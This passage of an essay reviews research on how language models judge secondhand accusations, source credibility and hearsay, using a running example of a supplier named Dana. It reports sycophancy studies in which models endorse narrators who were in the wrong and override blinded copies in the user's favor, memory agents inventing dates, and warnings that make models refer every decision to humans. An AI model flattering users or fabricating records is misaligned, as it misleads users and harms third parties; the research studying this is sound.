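Trusting a stranger that much may be reasonable when the stranger mentions a festival, but it would be too much for many accusations, because accusations are rarer. In the supplier example, there is only a 49% chance that the colleague really complained, even when the fairly accurate driver says so, because most suppliers never attract a complaint. None of Jhang's scenes included a claim about character, so models might discount an accusation more or less heavily than they discounted these sentences.

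Some estimates also moved in the wrong direction, which the averages don't show. In the seven configurations for which Jhang compared the two wordings, this happened 5% to 16% of the time after "you learned" and 8% to 22% of the time after "someone said". Some of these errors are noise, because each estimate came from a separate conversation, but noise alone wouldn't explain why they were more common after "someone said" in all seven configurations.

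In one extreme case, Gemma 4 26B was 80% sure of a statement about two college football players on game day. Its estimate fell to 0% when it "learned" that the players were all ten years old, but rose to 100% when someone merely said they were. A model that disbelieves a report should stay at 80%, because a worthless report isn't evidence for the opposite. An assistant that made this mistake after hearing a doubtful rumor about Dana would trust Dana more than if it had heard nothing.

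Jhang suggests that models may have learned a habit of human conversation, in which "someone said" can hint that the speaker has doubts. The experiment used no other phrase for secondhand claims, and "you learned" implies that the sentence after it is true. A phrase such as "a colleague who has bought from Dana for years told me" might get a very different response.

### Accusations in a game of Werewolf

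In the party game Werewolf, a few players are secretly wolves, and the rest, the villagers, try to identify them. The wolves try to mislead the villagers, often by accusing one of them. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, had language models play 200 seven-player games and collected 1,224 messages in which one player suspected or accused another. They then tested 40 configurations of open-weight models, which anyone can download, by showing each one what a surviving villager would see.

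Before each message, the model rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (strongly on the villagers' side) to +3 (strongly on the wolves' side). After reading the message, it rated how far its opinion of each had moved, again from −3 to +3. A shift of +1 meant the model had become moderately more suspicious.

Direct accusations raised suspicion of the accused by an average of 0.98 when the accuser was a villager and 0.74 when the accuser was a wolf. Softer expressions of suspicion had about half that effect or less. So the models responded somewhat to the strength of the accusation, whereas the people who judged strangers' faces in the earlier experiments barely reacted to "allegedly".

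Yang and colleagues also sorted the messages by what the model had thought of the accuser beforehand.

| Model's earlier opinion of the accuser | Rise in suspicion of the accused, accuser a villager | Rise in suspicion of the accused, accuser a wolf |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Neutral | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Distrusted | 0.33 | 0.14 |

Once a model trusted an accuser, it believed wolves and villagers about equally. Yang and colleagues see this as a failure to consider that a trusted accuser may be lying or mistaken. But the similarity is weak evidence of that failure, because the model didn't know who the wolves were. A wolf who has won the model's trust looks much like an honest villager, so even a perfect reasoner would respond to both similarly. If the model made a mistake, it may have made it earlier, by trusting the wolf.

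The bottom row is better evidence that the models gave accusations too much weight. An accusation from a probable wolf should usually make the accused look more like a villager, since wolves gain when the group turns on a villager. On average, the models still became slightly more suspicious of the accused. The largest models, with at least 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), did better. When they distrusted an accuser who was in fact a wolf, their suspicion of the accused fell by 0.12 and their suspicion of the accuser rose by 0.47.

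The language models also tended to trust players more after they accused someone. In the earlier model of an uncertain source, the colleague's surprising complaint lowered trust in the colleague. Trusting accusers more may be reasonable in Werewolf, where honest villagers are supposed to hunt for wolves and a player who accuses nobody looks suspicious. An assistant would be wrong to do the same in Dana's case, because calling a supplier a liar is no sign that a colleague is honest.

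Werewolf also differs from ordinary life in that every game contains wolves, who must deceive people to win, so both guilt and false accusations are much more common than among suppliers. Players get their roles at random, so being a wolf is a secret allegiance rather than a character trait. The largest model tested had 120 billion parameters, and the test didn't include Claude, GPT or Gemini. Because the ratings aren't probabilities, nobody can calculate whether a shift of 0.74 was too large.

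### What makes a source persuasive

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly. They then added a wrong answer to the prompt and varied who had suggested it. When the prompt included how often the source had been right before, the models followed sources with better records more often, as they should. The models also followed experts and reference works far more often than they followed the user. An unsupported claim from the user had slightly more influence than one from a neutral third party.

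This suggests that an assistant could make good use of a sentence such as "this colleague was right about four of the last five suppliers". It may be less careful about whether the user has relayed a claim accurately. The models were particularly likely to adopt a wrong answer when a lookup tool returned it, but most of them adopted it nearly as often when a user merely said that the tool had returned it. They seem to have made little allowance for the chance that the user had misread the result.

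A model can also resist claims without judging them well. In a comparison that included both right and wrong suggestions, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a trustworthy source, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 was much harder to mislead, but it distinguished less between the user and the better source. Similarly, instructions to avoid sycophancy made models less willing to follow reliable sources as well as users. An assistant trained only to resist claims might ignore both the colleague's complaint and the courier's page.

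Calling a source an "expert" makes language models more likely to accept its answer, even when they have no record of its accuracy. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) asked four models yes-or-no questions after telling them that a group of friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. The group's answer was set at random, so it was correct half the time. When a group of nine was wrong, the models followed experts 37% of the time and other language models 16% of the time on reading-comprehension questions, compared with 64% and 39% on moral questions. Friends had about as little influence as other language models.

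The models had no information showing that these experts were no more accurate than chance, and deferring to experts is usually sensible. But an assistant may mistake a title for relevant knowledge. If the user calls the colleague "our purchasing expert", the assistant may give the complaint more weight even if the colleague has never bought anything from Dana. It would do better to ask how many of Dana's shipments the colleague has handled.

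#### Motives

Models can also allow for a source's motives, at least when told what they are. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested models on recommendations for a product, medical treatment or investment. The recommender ranged from a stranger to a lover and stood to gain between $0 and $1,000. Models that answered without extended reasoning discounted the recommendations much as a rational listener would, with correlations above 0.78 (1 would be perfect agreement). Reasoning models matched the rational listener less closely, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.72.

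The agreement nearly disappeared when the models judged 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos, with a correlation with the rational listener below 0.2. The extra material in the transcripts seems to have distracted the models from the speaker's interests, and a prompt that drew attention to intentions and incentives helped considerably. So an assistant will probably discount the colleague's complaint if the user says that the colleague's brother owns a rival firm, but it may need a reminder to look for that fact if it appears only in the signature of a long forwarded email.

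#### Reliability and repetition

Sometimes the prompt gives only the source's name, and the model has to judge how reliable the source is. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models numerical questions, such as what share of Americans held some opinion in 1973, then told them that a named news site had given a different figure. The models changed their answers by about as much for unreliable sites as for reliable ones. A site's popularity had about twice as much effect as its reliability, but both effects were small.

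Newer and larger models were better at moving toward true figures and away from false ones, but they were no better at telling good sources from bad. The models tested ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, so they don't include the newest ones. Several simple instructions improved some aspect of the models' judgment, including asking them to rate the source's reliability before they answered. An assistant has even less information about Dana's accuser, because the colleague has no public record to recall.

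Models are better at distinguishing broad types of source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or product. Most models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. But all 13 switched to the social media user's version when the researchers printed that user's table twice under the same username. Printing the two copies under different usernames had only a slightly larger effect.

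A further test showed that the models were responding to the repeated text rather than to the number of people who agreed, which is nearly the reverse of how corroboration should work. When the researchers printed the table once with both usernames above it, the models went back to preferring the government.

In Dana's case, a user could cause the same problem by pasting in an email thread that quotes the colleague's complaint under every reply. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Extra training combined with a prompt about credibility reduced the effect by up to 79% in one small model. The test with the two usernames suggests a simpler remedy, in which an assistant lists each claim once, followed by the names of everyone who made it. The models in these tests had to choose an answer without reasoning first, so a model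 that can reason before answering might notice the duplicates on its own.

#### Who the source is

Models sometimes discount a claim unfairly because of where its source comes from. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on social and political subjects, while changing who had supposedly written them. All four agreed less when told the writer was "a person from China" than when told it was "a person". DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, showed the largest drop. Its agreement fell by about 6 percentage points overall and by 24 on international politics, compared with its ratings when no author was named.

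DeepSeek Reasoner gave one statement supporting Taiwan's independence a score of 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its explanation for the 0% was that a Chinese person would be expected to hold the opposite view. But the argument was the same in both cases, and the supposed author's nationality didn't make it worse. Discounting the colleague's complaint in this way would be what Fricker calls testimonial injustice. Many of these statements were opinions, so the drop may be larger or smaller for factual reports about a shipment.

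### When only one side tells the story

Most of these experiments gave the model a single labeled claim. Users usually tell a longer story about the absent person, and they often want to know what that person was thinking. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 short accounts of ambiguous behavior, such as a supervisor seeming cold in two recent meetings, and gave each one to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash. Only 9 of the 72 replies left the question open. The rest often used words such as "maybe" but still favored one explanation, or gave advice that made sense only if one explanation was right.

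When people told their own stories, the models built on their interpretation in 36% of replies, compared with 19% when an outsider described a similar situation. But with outsiders' stories, the models more often replaced the suggested interpretation with a different, equally confident one (17% compared with 8%). In total, they settled on a single interpretation in 44% of replies to first-person stories and 36% of replies to outsiders' stories. A user who describes the quarrel with Dana as if it were somebody else's may therefore get less agreement but not much more caution.

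One researcher classified the replies, which date from March 2025, by a strict standard. A reply failed if any of its recommendations presupposed a particular explanation. The standard is still useful for an assistant. For example, "Ask Dana for the tracking number" would pass because it is good advice whether Dana is honest, careless or lying, while "Tell Dana you know the date was false" would fail.

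How a user asks may make a large difference. Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Too Much Into It?*, asked eight models for a numbered list of plausible explanations for each of 604 ambiguous episodes, and the models expressed high certainty only about 5% of the time. A scripted user then returned to the same episode three more times, finally asking for a clearer answer. By the end, the models' answers were more certain and more favorable to the user, although the user had given no new information about what had happened.

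The models were more certain after all three requests than after the final one alone, so the repeated questions seem to have had an effect beyond that of asking for a clearer answer. The episodes were synthetic and another model scored the replies, so the direction of the effect matters more than the exact figures. If a user keeps asking about Dana, the assistant could become much more confident even though the only evidence is still one complaint.

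Models also side with narrators whose own stories count against them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* includes a test of 11 models on 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum about personal quarrels, all by narrators whom the forum's readers had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the narrator's actions in 51% of these cases.

The forum's readers also judged from the narrator's account alone, so missing the other side can't fully explain the models' mistake. The models often overlooked or excused what the narrator had admitted. However, the test included no narrators who were in the right, so a model that blamed every narrator would have gotten a perfect score.

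This kind of agreement can also affect what the user does next. In another experiment in the same study, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic model or a less agreeable one. Those who talked to the sycophantic model were about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. If the same thing happened with Dana, the user might not ask Dana for an explanation, so the assistant would never see one.

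On factual questions, Shapira and colleagues found little sign that models do this to please the user. When they told models that only an independent grader would see the answer, the models followed the user's mistaken belief about as often as when the user would see it. The models seem to have given too much weight to whatever the prompt contained. If the same is true of stories about people, adding Dana's emails and the order records to the conversation may help Dana more than telling the assistant not to flatter the user. Personal quarrels may be different, though, because a user has much more to lose from hearing "you were unfair to Dana" than from getting a trivia question wrong.

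## Whether a report can be set aside, and whether the person's own answer undoes it

The second view asks the assistant to keep the colleague's remark out, which works only if the assistant never sees the remark or can disregard it. Psychologists have tested whether people can disregard such remarks, mostly by asking volunteers to act as jurors, with discouraging results. Language models can do so in some tasks but not in others.

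### Jurors who hear what they should ignore

*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence moved verdicts in the direction it pointed, and a judge's order to ignore it did not remove the effect. Appeals courts still treat the order as enough protection for a defendant (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024, *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*). The order may still have reduced the effect, so these results don't show that such orders are useless.

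A limiting instruction can be harder to follow than an order to forget, because it asks jurors to use a fact for one purpose and not for another. Hunt and Budesheim tested this in *How jurors use and misuse character evidence* (2004). When a prosecutor challenges a defendant's character witness, as in *Michelson*, jurors are supposed to use the challenge only to judge the witness. In two experiments, praise from the witness did not affect mock jurors' judgments of guilt. But when the prosecutor cross-examined the witness, the jurors judged the defendant more harshly than when nobody mentioned his character.

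Praise did help in an older experiment, in which Lupfer, Cohen and colleagues showed two short civil trials to 28 mock juries (*Presenting Favorable and Unfavorable Character Evidence to Juries*, 1986). Favorable information won votes for the defendant, but unfavorable information had more influence. An assistant could cause the same backlash as a cross-examiner. Suppose a second colleague vouches for Dana, and the assistant asks whether that colleague knows about the wrong date in March. That is reasonable to ask, but if the user had already mentioned March, the question adds no evidence against Dana and should not lower anyone's opinion further.

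In *Convictions Based on Character* (2018), Cicchini and White tested a limiting instruction on 249 mock jurors. Each read a trial summary in which a woman said that John had touched her without her consent after she fell asleep at a party. For 124 of the jurors, both sides agreed that John was the man standing over her and that no other man had come into the room. The other 125 read that John had been convicted three years earlier of touching a different woman after the two had been drinking. Their instruction was to use this conviction only to decide whether John was the man in question, and not to conclude that he was a bad person and therefore guilty.

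The first group already had conclusive proof of who the man was, so the second group should not have convicted more often if it had obeyed the instruction. But 48% of the second group voted guilty, compared with 33% of the first, and the second group was slightly more confident (7.0 out of 10, compared with 6.4). Cicchini and White had chosen the most defendant-friendly instruction they could find.

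The experiment can't show whether the instruction reduced the conviction's influence, because no group read about the conviction without the instruction. It shows only that some influence probably remained. The agreed facts also matched John's own account of where he had stood, which may have made him seem more honest to the first group. And a similar conviction is some evidence of guilt, so people who disobeyed the instruction were not necessarily reasoning badly.

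The results were more encouraging when jurors had plenty of other evidence. Cheung and Lagnado (2023), in *Defendant character influences mock juror judgments of blame, guilt, and punishment*, gave 143 people the transcript of a theft trial and asked for their judgments at five points. Some participants read that a guard had seen the defendant helping an elderly woman with her bags. Others read that he had been rude to an elderly woman, and later that he had convictions for domestic violence and disorderly conduct. A third group learned nothing about his character. The groups' ratings of guilt and blame moved apart after the guard's remark, mainly because participants became more lenient toward the helpful man. They converged again as participants read more of the case.

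The desire to punish did not converge in the same way, and at the end participants still wanted to punish the man with the bad character more. The judge had told them to use character only to assess credibility, yet their ratings of the defendant's credibility did not differ reliably between the groups. The case against him was so strong that only 22 of the 143 voted not guilty, so the experiment can't show how character would affect a close verdict. If users think the same way, a courier's page may settle their doubts about Dana's shipment without changing their wish to drop Dana.

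Evidence of bad character can also stop people from thinking of innocent explanations. In *Asymmetries in prior conviction reasoning*, Cowley and Colyer asked 72 people about a man accused of killing a small child. Half learned that he had been in prison for abusing another child. Some in each half learned that a left-handed person had struck the blow and that the accused was left-handed, as about one person in ten is. One participant in 12 voted guilty with the left-handed match alone, three in 12 with the earlier conviction alone, and five in 12 with both.

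Cowley and Colyer think the conviction acted as a lens that made the other evidence look stronger. But correct arithmetic can produce the same pattern. A match with a likelihood ratio of ten raises a 5% chance of guilt to 34% and a 50% chance to 91%, and only the second figure comes close to justifying a guilty verdict. Of the 43 possibilities participants suggested that pointed to innocence, only 30% came from people who knew about the conviction. This is more worrying, because a conviction may make an innocent explanation less likely but doesn't justify overlooking it.

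Trying hard to ignore a report can also cause the opposite mistake. According to *Can Jurors Ignore Inadmissible Evidence*, some jurors try so hard that they become biased in the defendant's favor. To ignore a report properly, a listener has to know how much it changed their mind and undo exactly that much.

### What warnings do for language models

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that grade text can ignore an earlier grade. Eight models, all now old, scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In some trials, the prompt called the text a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models then gave lower scores on average, by between 0.03 points (Llama 3.3 70B) and 0.71 points (Claude 4.5 Sonnet).

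The models weren't told that the earlier scores were random, and a genuine low score would be some evidence of a poor text. But a very low score should be stronger evidence than a near pass. When GPT-4.1 graded one piece of creative writing, an earlier 3.9 had about as much effect as an earlier 1.0, though lower scores had more effect on its grade for another text. An assistant that reacted like this to accusations might judge Dana as harshly for one wrong date as for a forged tracking number.

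Kapetanovic and colleagues then tried two remedies on GPT-4.1: an instruction to work through the grading criteria step by step, and a warning to disregard earlier verdicts. They tested both on a single summary and on 441 business messages that an older system had sorted into three categories, 219 correctly and 222 incorrectly. GPT-4.1 classified every message with and without a wrong label in view. The table shows the effect of seeing the earlier score or label.

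| Effect of seeing the earlier verdict | No remedy | Step-by-step reasoning | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the summary | −0.43 | −0.63 | −0.46 |
| Accuracy on the 219 messages (percentage points) | −7.8 | −5.5 | 0.0 |
| Repetition of the old system's errors on the 222 messages (percentage points) | +15.8 | +15.3 | +7.7 |

Step-by-step reasoning made the problem worse for the summary and did not clearly help with the messages. The warning did not help with the summary either, but it removed the average loss of accuracy on the first set of messages and halved the effect on the second. Even with the warning, GPT-4.1 changed seven correct answers to match the wrong label it was shown. The average loss in the table is zero because improvements on other messages offset these errors, so a supplier could still be misjudged over a single email.

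The summary also shows that a warning can easily seem to reduce bias when it doesn't. The warning raised GPT-4.1's average grade from 3.82 to 4.04 in trials with an earlier score. But it also raised the average from 4.25 to 4.50 in trials with no earlier score to ignore, so it made GPT-4.1 more generous without making it less biased. An assistant told to ignore the colleague might likewise rate every supplier more generously and still rank Dana too low.

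Other evidence is just as mixed. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models were less influenced by an irrelevant starting number, and another in which stronger GPT models were still influenced even when told to ignore it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) notes that model judges often ignore a wrong reference answer.

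Part of the difference may depend on what other information the model has. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), a suggested number typically had no effect on gpt-oss-120B's answers to general-knowledge questions, but the model almost copied the number when asked about an invented quantity. Copying may be sensible when a model has no other information. An assistant that has never dealt with Dana also has little else to go on, so it may set aside the colleague's remark more easily if the user also supplies the share of suppliers who are unreliable or a link to the courier's page.

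### Keeping the report out of the first reading

Removing a report is more dependable than a warning because a model can't be influenced by words it never receives. Kapetanovic and colleagues call removal the direct safeguard when the information is irrelevant. An assistant can't remove a remark from its own conversation, but it may be able to send Dana's email to a fresh copy of itself. AMEL's results on earlier verdicts also support this remedy. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* shows that the copy is necessary because models, like people, could not accurately simulate the answer they would have given without a piece of information. They could get that answer by calling a copy that lacked it.

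In a blind first reading, the assistant starts from the copy's answer and uses the complaint only afterward. Suppose the copy reads the email, knows how often suppliers' emails are true, and puts the chance that the shipment left on Tuesday at 95%. The assistant then considers the complaint and lowers the estimate to 83%. The user can see the 12-point drop and ask whether one colleague's opinion deserves that much weight. A second estimate of 60% would be a mistake, because in the supplier example the email would still have a 70% chance of being true even if Dana were certainly unreliable.

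The first estimate can distort the second, as an earlier estimate did when a model assessed hospital patients. A second fresh copy could avoid this by reading the email and the complaint together without seeing the first figure. The assistant may also disregard the blinded copy's answer. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation*, models sometimes knowingly overrode their blinded copies in the user's favor. Recording both answers at least makes such overrides visible.

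Sometimes the assistant can't separate the accusation from the email. If Dana writes, "I'm sorry about March, but this one really did leave on Tuesday," a fresh copy of the assistant that hasn't seen the accusation can still guess that somebody complained. If Dana is well known, the copy may have learned of the accusation in training. Many assistants also can't start a fresh copy.

Removing too much can also cause errors. Suppose the colleague called Dana a liar and added that Dana's firm marks orders as dispatched when it prints the label. A copy of the assistant that received neither remark would misunderstand "dispatched" in Dana's email. The assistant should remove the insult and keep the detail about labels, but it can only make that choice after reading both.

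### When the person answers

Courts let the accused respond, and an assistant can suggest that the user ask Dana for an explanation. The closest test of how models treat such answers is JuryBench, from *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026). It uses 500 invented criminal cases with no obvious verdict. Twenty models played jurors with a range of political views and made 432,000 decisions. They judged the cases with and without a statement of about 15 sentences, in which the defendant might justify the act, express remorse or appeal for sympathy.

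The statement left 68% to 86% of verdicts unchanged, depending on the model. It made the average verdict more severe in 15 of the 20 models, but by at most 0.6 points on a 15-point scale. Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts became harsher in 14% of cases and milder in 8%, while Gemini 3 Flash's became harsher in 5% and milder in 15%. Some simulated jurors treated regret as an admission of guilt, and others distrusted a statement because it was emotional or seemed inconsistent.

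Wu compares the models' unchanged verdicts to those of human jurors who decide early and don't change their minds. But a verdict can also stay the same because the defendant's statement contains little new evidence. The cases had no correct verdicts, so nobody can tell whether the models gave the statements too little weight. Defendants also tended to benefit more from speaking when their background suited a juror's politics. The models had been assigned those politics, so an assistant without such a role might not respond the same way.

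JuryBench varied the defendants' backgrounds and statements, but not whether jurors had heard bad reports about a defendant's character, so it can't show whether Dana's answer would undo the colleague's complaint. It does show that answering can hurt the person who answers. An assistant can guard against this by asking how likely a reliable supplier would be to give the same answer.

A bare denial should barely change the assistant's estimate. If 99% of reliable suppliers and 95% of unreliable ones would deny the accusation, Dana's denial lowers the chance that Dana is unreliable from 53% to 52%. An apology for the confusion should not count as a confession, because reliable suppliers often apologize to annoyed customers.

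An explanation that the user can check is much more valuable. Suppose Dana replies that the order system can mark orders as dispatched while they are still in the warehouse, and that the colleague saw this happen and took it for a lie. If the colleague confirms that this was the whole complaint, and reliable suppliers are as likely as unreliable ones to use such a system, the complaint is no longer evidence against Dana, and the chance that Dana is unreliable returns to 10%. But the explanation also gives the user a new reason to doubt the Tuesday email, since Dana may have relied on the system again, and this makes the tracking number more important.

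### An advocate for the absent person

If Dana can't be reached, the assistant can have a model argue Dana's side. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, tried this on models that predict criminal verdicts. Written judgments usually describe the facts from the prosecution's side, much as the user's story comes from the colleague's side, and the models' predictions tended to follow the prosecution's account.

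Jeong and Lee's procedure is used to decide whether the defendant committed the offense, whether something such as self-defense justified it, and whether the defendant can be held responsible. At each step, a model acting as judge gives an opinion, the same model acting as defense lawyer looks for reasonable doubt, and the judge then reconsiders. The table compares this procedure with a similar one without the lawyer, using 3,412 real South Korean judgments. The last column gives the likelihood ratio of a guilty verdict, which is how many times as likely the model was to convict a guilty defendant as an innocent one.

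| Model | Innocent defendants convicted, without and with the lawyer | Guilty defendants acquitted, without and with the lawyer | Likelihood ratio of a guilty verdict, without and with the lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84%, 17% | 10%, 31% | 1.1, 4.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90%, 30% | 1%, 36% | 1.1, 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37%, 46% | 45%, 19% | 1.5, 1.7 |

A guilty verdict from Qwen or Gemma was almost worthless as evidence without the defense lawyer. Adding the lawyer made it some evidence of guilt, but both models also acquitted many more guilty defendants. Llama convicted more innocent defendants with the lawyer than without. The benefit was also smaller for two commercial models on the same real cases, where the share of innocent defendants convicted fell from 77% to 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 60% to 58% for GPT-4.1 mini.

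The lawyer's role seems to matter more than having a second opinion. In a separate test with artificially created acquittals, Qwen convicted 23% of innocent defendants with the lawyer, 39% with no lawyer and 56% with a general critic in the lawyer's place. But the lawyer also increased the share of guilty defendants acquitted from 2% to 22%. Jeong and Lee conclude that the lawyer in that test mainly changed how readily the model convicted, without improving its reasoning.

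In Dana's case, an advocate could supply the innocent explanations that people tend to overlook once they have heard something bad. Even without evidence that any of them happened, these explanations can correct the assistant's estimate of how often reliable suppliers attract complaints. Suppose the assistant first assumes that 2% do. The complaint then has a ratio of 25, and the chance that Dana is unreliable is 74%. The advocate mentions misread tracking pages, courier delays and price disputes, and the assistant raises its estimate to 5%. The ratio falls to 10, and the chance that Dana is unreliable falls to 53%.

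### Choosing a remedy

The best remedy depends on whether the complaint is relevant to the task. If the user only wants Dana's email translated or its quantities added up, using a fresh copy without the complaint loses no useful information. The complaint is relevant to the note promising delivery by Friday, and a blind first reading lets the assistant use the complaint while showing how much difference it made. An instruction to ignore the colleague is the easiest remedy and may be the only one available in a single conversation, but it needs testing on the model and task in question.

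An advocate is most useful before a decision that could seriously harm Dana, such as cancelling a contract. It takes extra computing time and will sometimes argue away a true warning, so it makes less sense for deciding whether to request a tracking number, which the user should do anyway.

Combining remedies can also overcorrect. When Jeong and Lee added their lawyer to a model already trained to recognize innocence, the model acquitted 99.6% of guilty defendants. An assistant told to distrust accusations, ignore the colleague and argue for Dana could dismiss a warning the user needed. An advocate also can't replace Dana, who may know whether the courier really was late.

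## What changes when a report is stored or passed on

When a person wrongly believes a rumor about Dana, the mistake usually stays with that person and perhaps a few friends. But an assistant may save its version of the rumor in memory, put it in a summary for the user's coworkers, or send it to another agent, and later readers see only the assistant's wording.

Suppose the colleague had been more careful, and the user had typed, "A colleague says Dana may have lied about a dispatch date in March." The table shows how this sentence changes over three rewrites. The last column shows roughly how likely the Tuesday email would seem to a reader who took each version at face value.

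| Stage | Wording | What has gone | Chance that the email is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | "A colleague says Dana may have lied about a dispatch date in March" | Nothing | 91% |
| Summary | "A colleague says Dana lied about a dispatch date in March" | The hedge | 83% |
| Memory note | "Dana lied about a dispatch date" | The source and the date | 80% |
| Another agent's supplier list | "Dana: unreliable" | The act | 70% |

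The 91% figure is based on the assumption that people make such a tentative complaint three times as often about unreliable suppliers as about reliable ones. Dropping "may" makes the complaint look like the firm one in the earlier example, which had a ratio of ten. Dropping the mention of the colleague makes it look as if a false statement had been proven, and the label alone gives the reader no reason for doubt. Trust in the email falls by 21 points although nobody has learned anything new about Dana.

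### Where the hedge, the source and the date go missing

Language models often change how certain a sentence sounds, even when asked only to rephrase it. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite single sentences from scientific findings and X-ray reports. Another model judged whether each new sentence sounded more or less certain than the original. On average, the five models changed the certainty in 30% to 49% of their outputs, and most were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. Repeatedly paraphrasing the X-ray reports made this worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

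The colleague's doubts may be especially easy to lose because people usually express them informally. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that shortening transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos mainly removed conversational hedges, while more formal expressions of uncertainty tended to survive. "I sort of wondered about Dana's dates" may therefore be more likely to be cut than "the date is unconfirmed". The source of a claim can disappear too. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a study of tools that answer questions about documents, found models turning one person's opinion into a general fact. Even when they kept a phrase such as "is seen as", they didn't say whose view it was.

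Memory systems make these losses last. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is told "someone said Alice was promoted this morning" and stores "Alice was elevated to administrator status on August 3, 2026." Kwon also gave ten rumors to mem0, a memory product for AI agents, which saved notes about eight of them. An automatic checker flagged five of the eight, though it also wrongly flagged one of five notes based on confident statements. One note turned a rumor about Alice's access into a promotion in late July or early August, a date mem0 had made up.

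The kind of error in a note depends on its source material. Kwon examined 20 bad notes from conversations written to contain hearsay, and 11 had lost a hedge, a source or a similar qualification. Only 2 of 29 bad notes from business emails had this fault. The other 27 were wrong, invented or inferred. One said that Lynn and Steve worked together in logistics, based on an email that asked them both whether logistics could build a report. These counts cover only the bad notes, and Kwon was the only person who labeled the email notes. Still, they suggest that an assistant should check a note based on gossip for missing qualifications, and a note based on Dana's emails for claims that nobody wrote.

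Asking a model to do the checking may not be enough. When Kwon asked Claude Sonnet 5 whether real notes would mislead a later reader, it caught only half of the misleading ones. Judging by their explanations, the models Kwon tested missed misleading notes because they checked whether the main fact had survived and overlooked that the doubt about it had been left out.

A note can also become outdated without anyone rewriting it. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested two memory products on conversations about an employee who was no longer an administrator. Both products corrected their notes if the change came up in the same conversation. If the change happened outside the conversation, they kept the old claim with nothing to show its age, and an agent relying on it wrongly granted about 70% of the employee's requests for access. Similarly, if the colleague finds out in April that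 the courier was to blame and never tells the assistant, the assistant will still have a note accusing Dana in autumn.

Merging notes can make a claim look better supported than it is. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a system that combined similar lessons an agent had learned from its tasks. One version dropped the record of how much support each lesson had. Another counted a supporting item twice whenever the model listed it twice. The same kind of double counting could turn one colleague's complaint into two, which would raise the chance that Dana is unreliable from 53% to 92%.

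*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which mostly tested repeated translation, found that texts usually became more distorted when they passed through longer chains of models. This distortion may be hard to notice. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people read either original texts or versions that AI had retold 100 times. The retold versions seemed more polished and credible to readers but conveyed the facts less well.

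### What the next reader does with a note

A lost hedge matters because models respond strongly to confident wording. In *Manufactured Confidence*, five models decided who could use a computer system, and a note in their memory wrongly listed Alice as an administrator. When the claim was worded as fact, all five wrongly granted access 81% of the time. Attributing the claim to a user made little or no difference to four of them, but adding "probably" cut the rate to between 0% and 40%.

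"Reportedly" worked much less well. Four of the five models granted access as often as they did without a hedge, much like the people in the earlier experiments who ignored "allegedly". Kwon separately tested GPT-5.4, a stronger model, which almost always took into account that the note was hearsay, so newer models may have less trouble with this. This test also concerned computer access, and its note about Alice was always false, so a note about Dana's character might affect models differently.

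Warning labels worked poorly. Several models ignored the word "unverified" beside a confident claim. An instruction not to trust the note made all five refer every decision to a human, even when the note was correct. The three models tested with access to a reliable staff directory as well as the note did much better, making no wrong grants and referring no decisions to a human. The courier's page could serve the same purpose in Dana's case.

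It also helps to write a better note in the first place. Telling the memory system to keep the speaker's doubts cut wrong grants based on hearsay from 45% to 10%, and it didn't make the agent hesitate over claims that people had stated confidently. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, tested a format with separate labels, which for Dana might look like this:

- Claim: Dana gave a false dispatch date
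- Source: a colleague, through the user
- Certainty: unconfirmed
- As of: March

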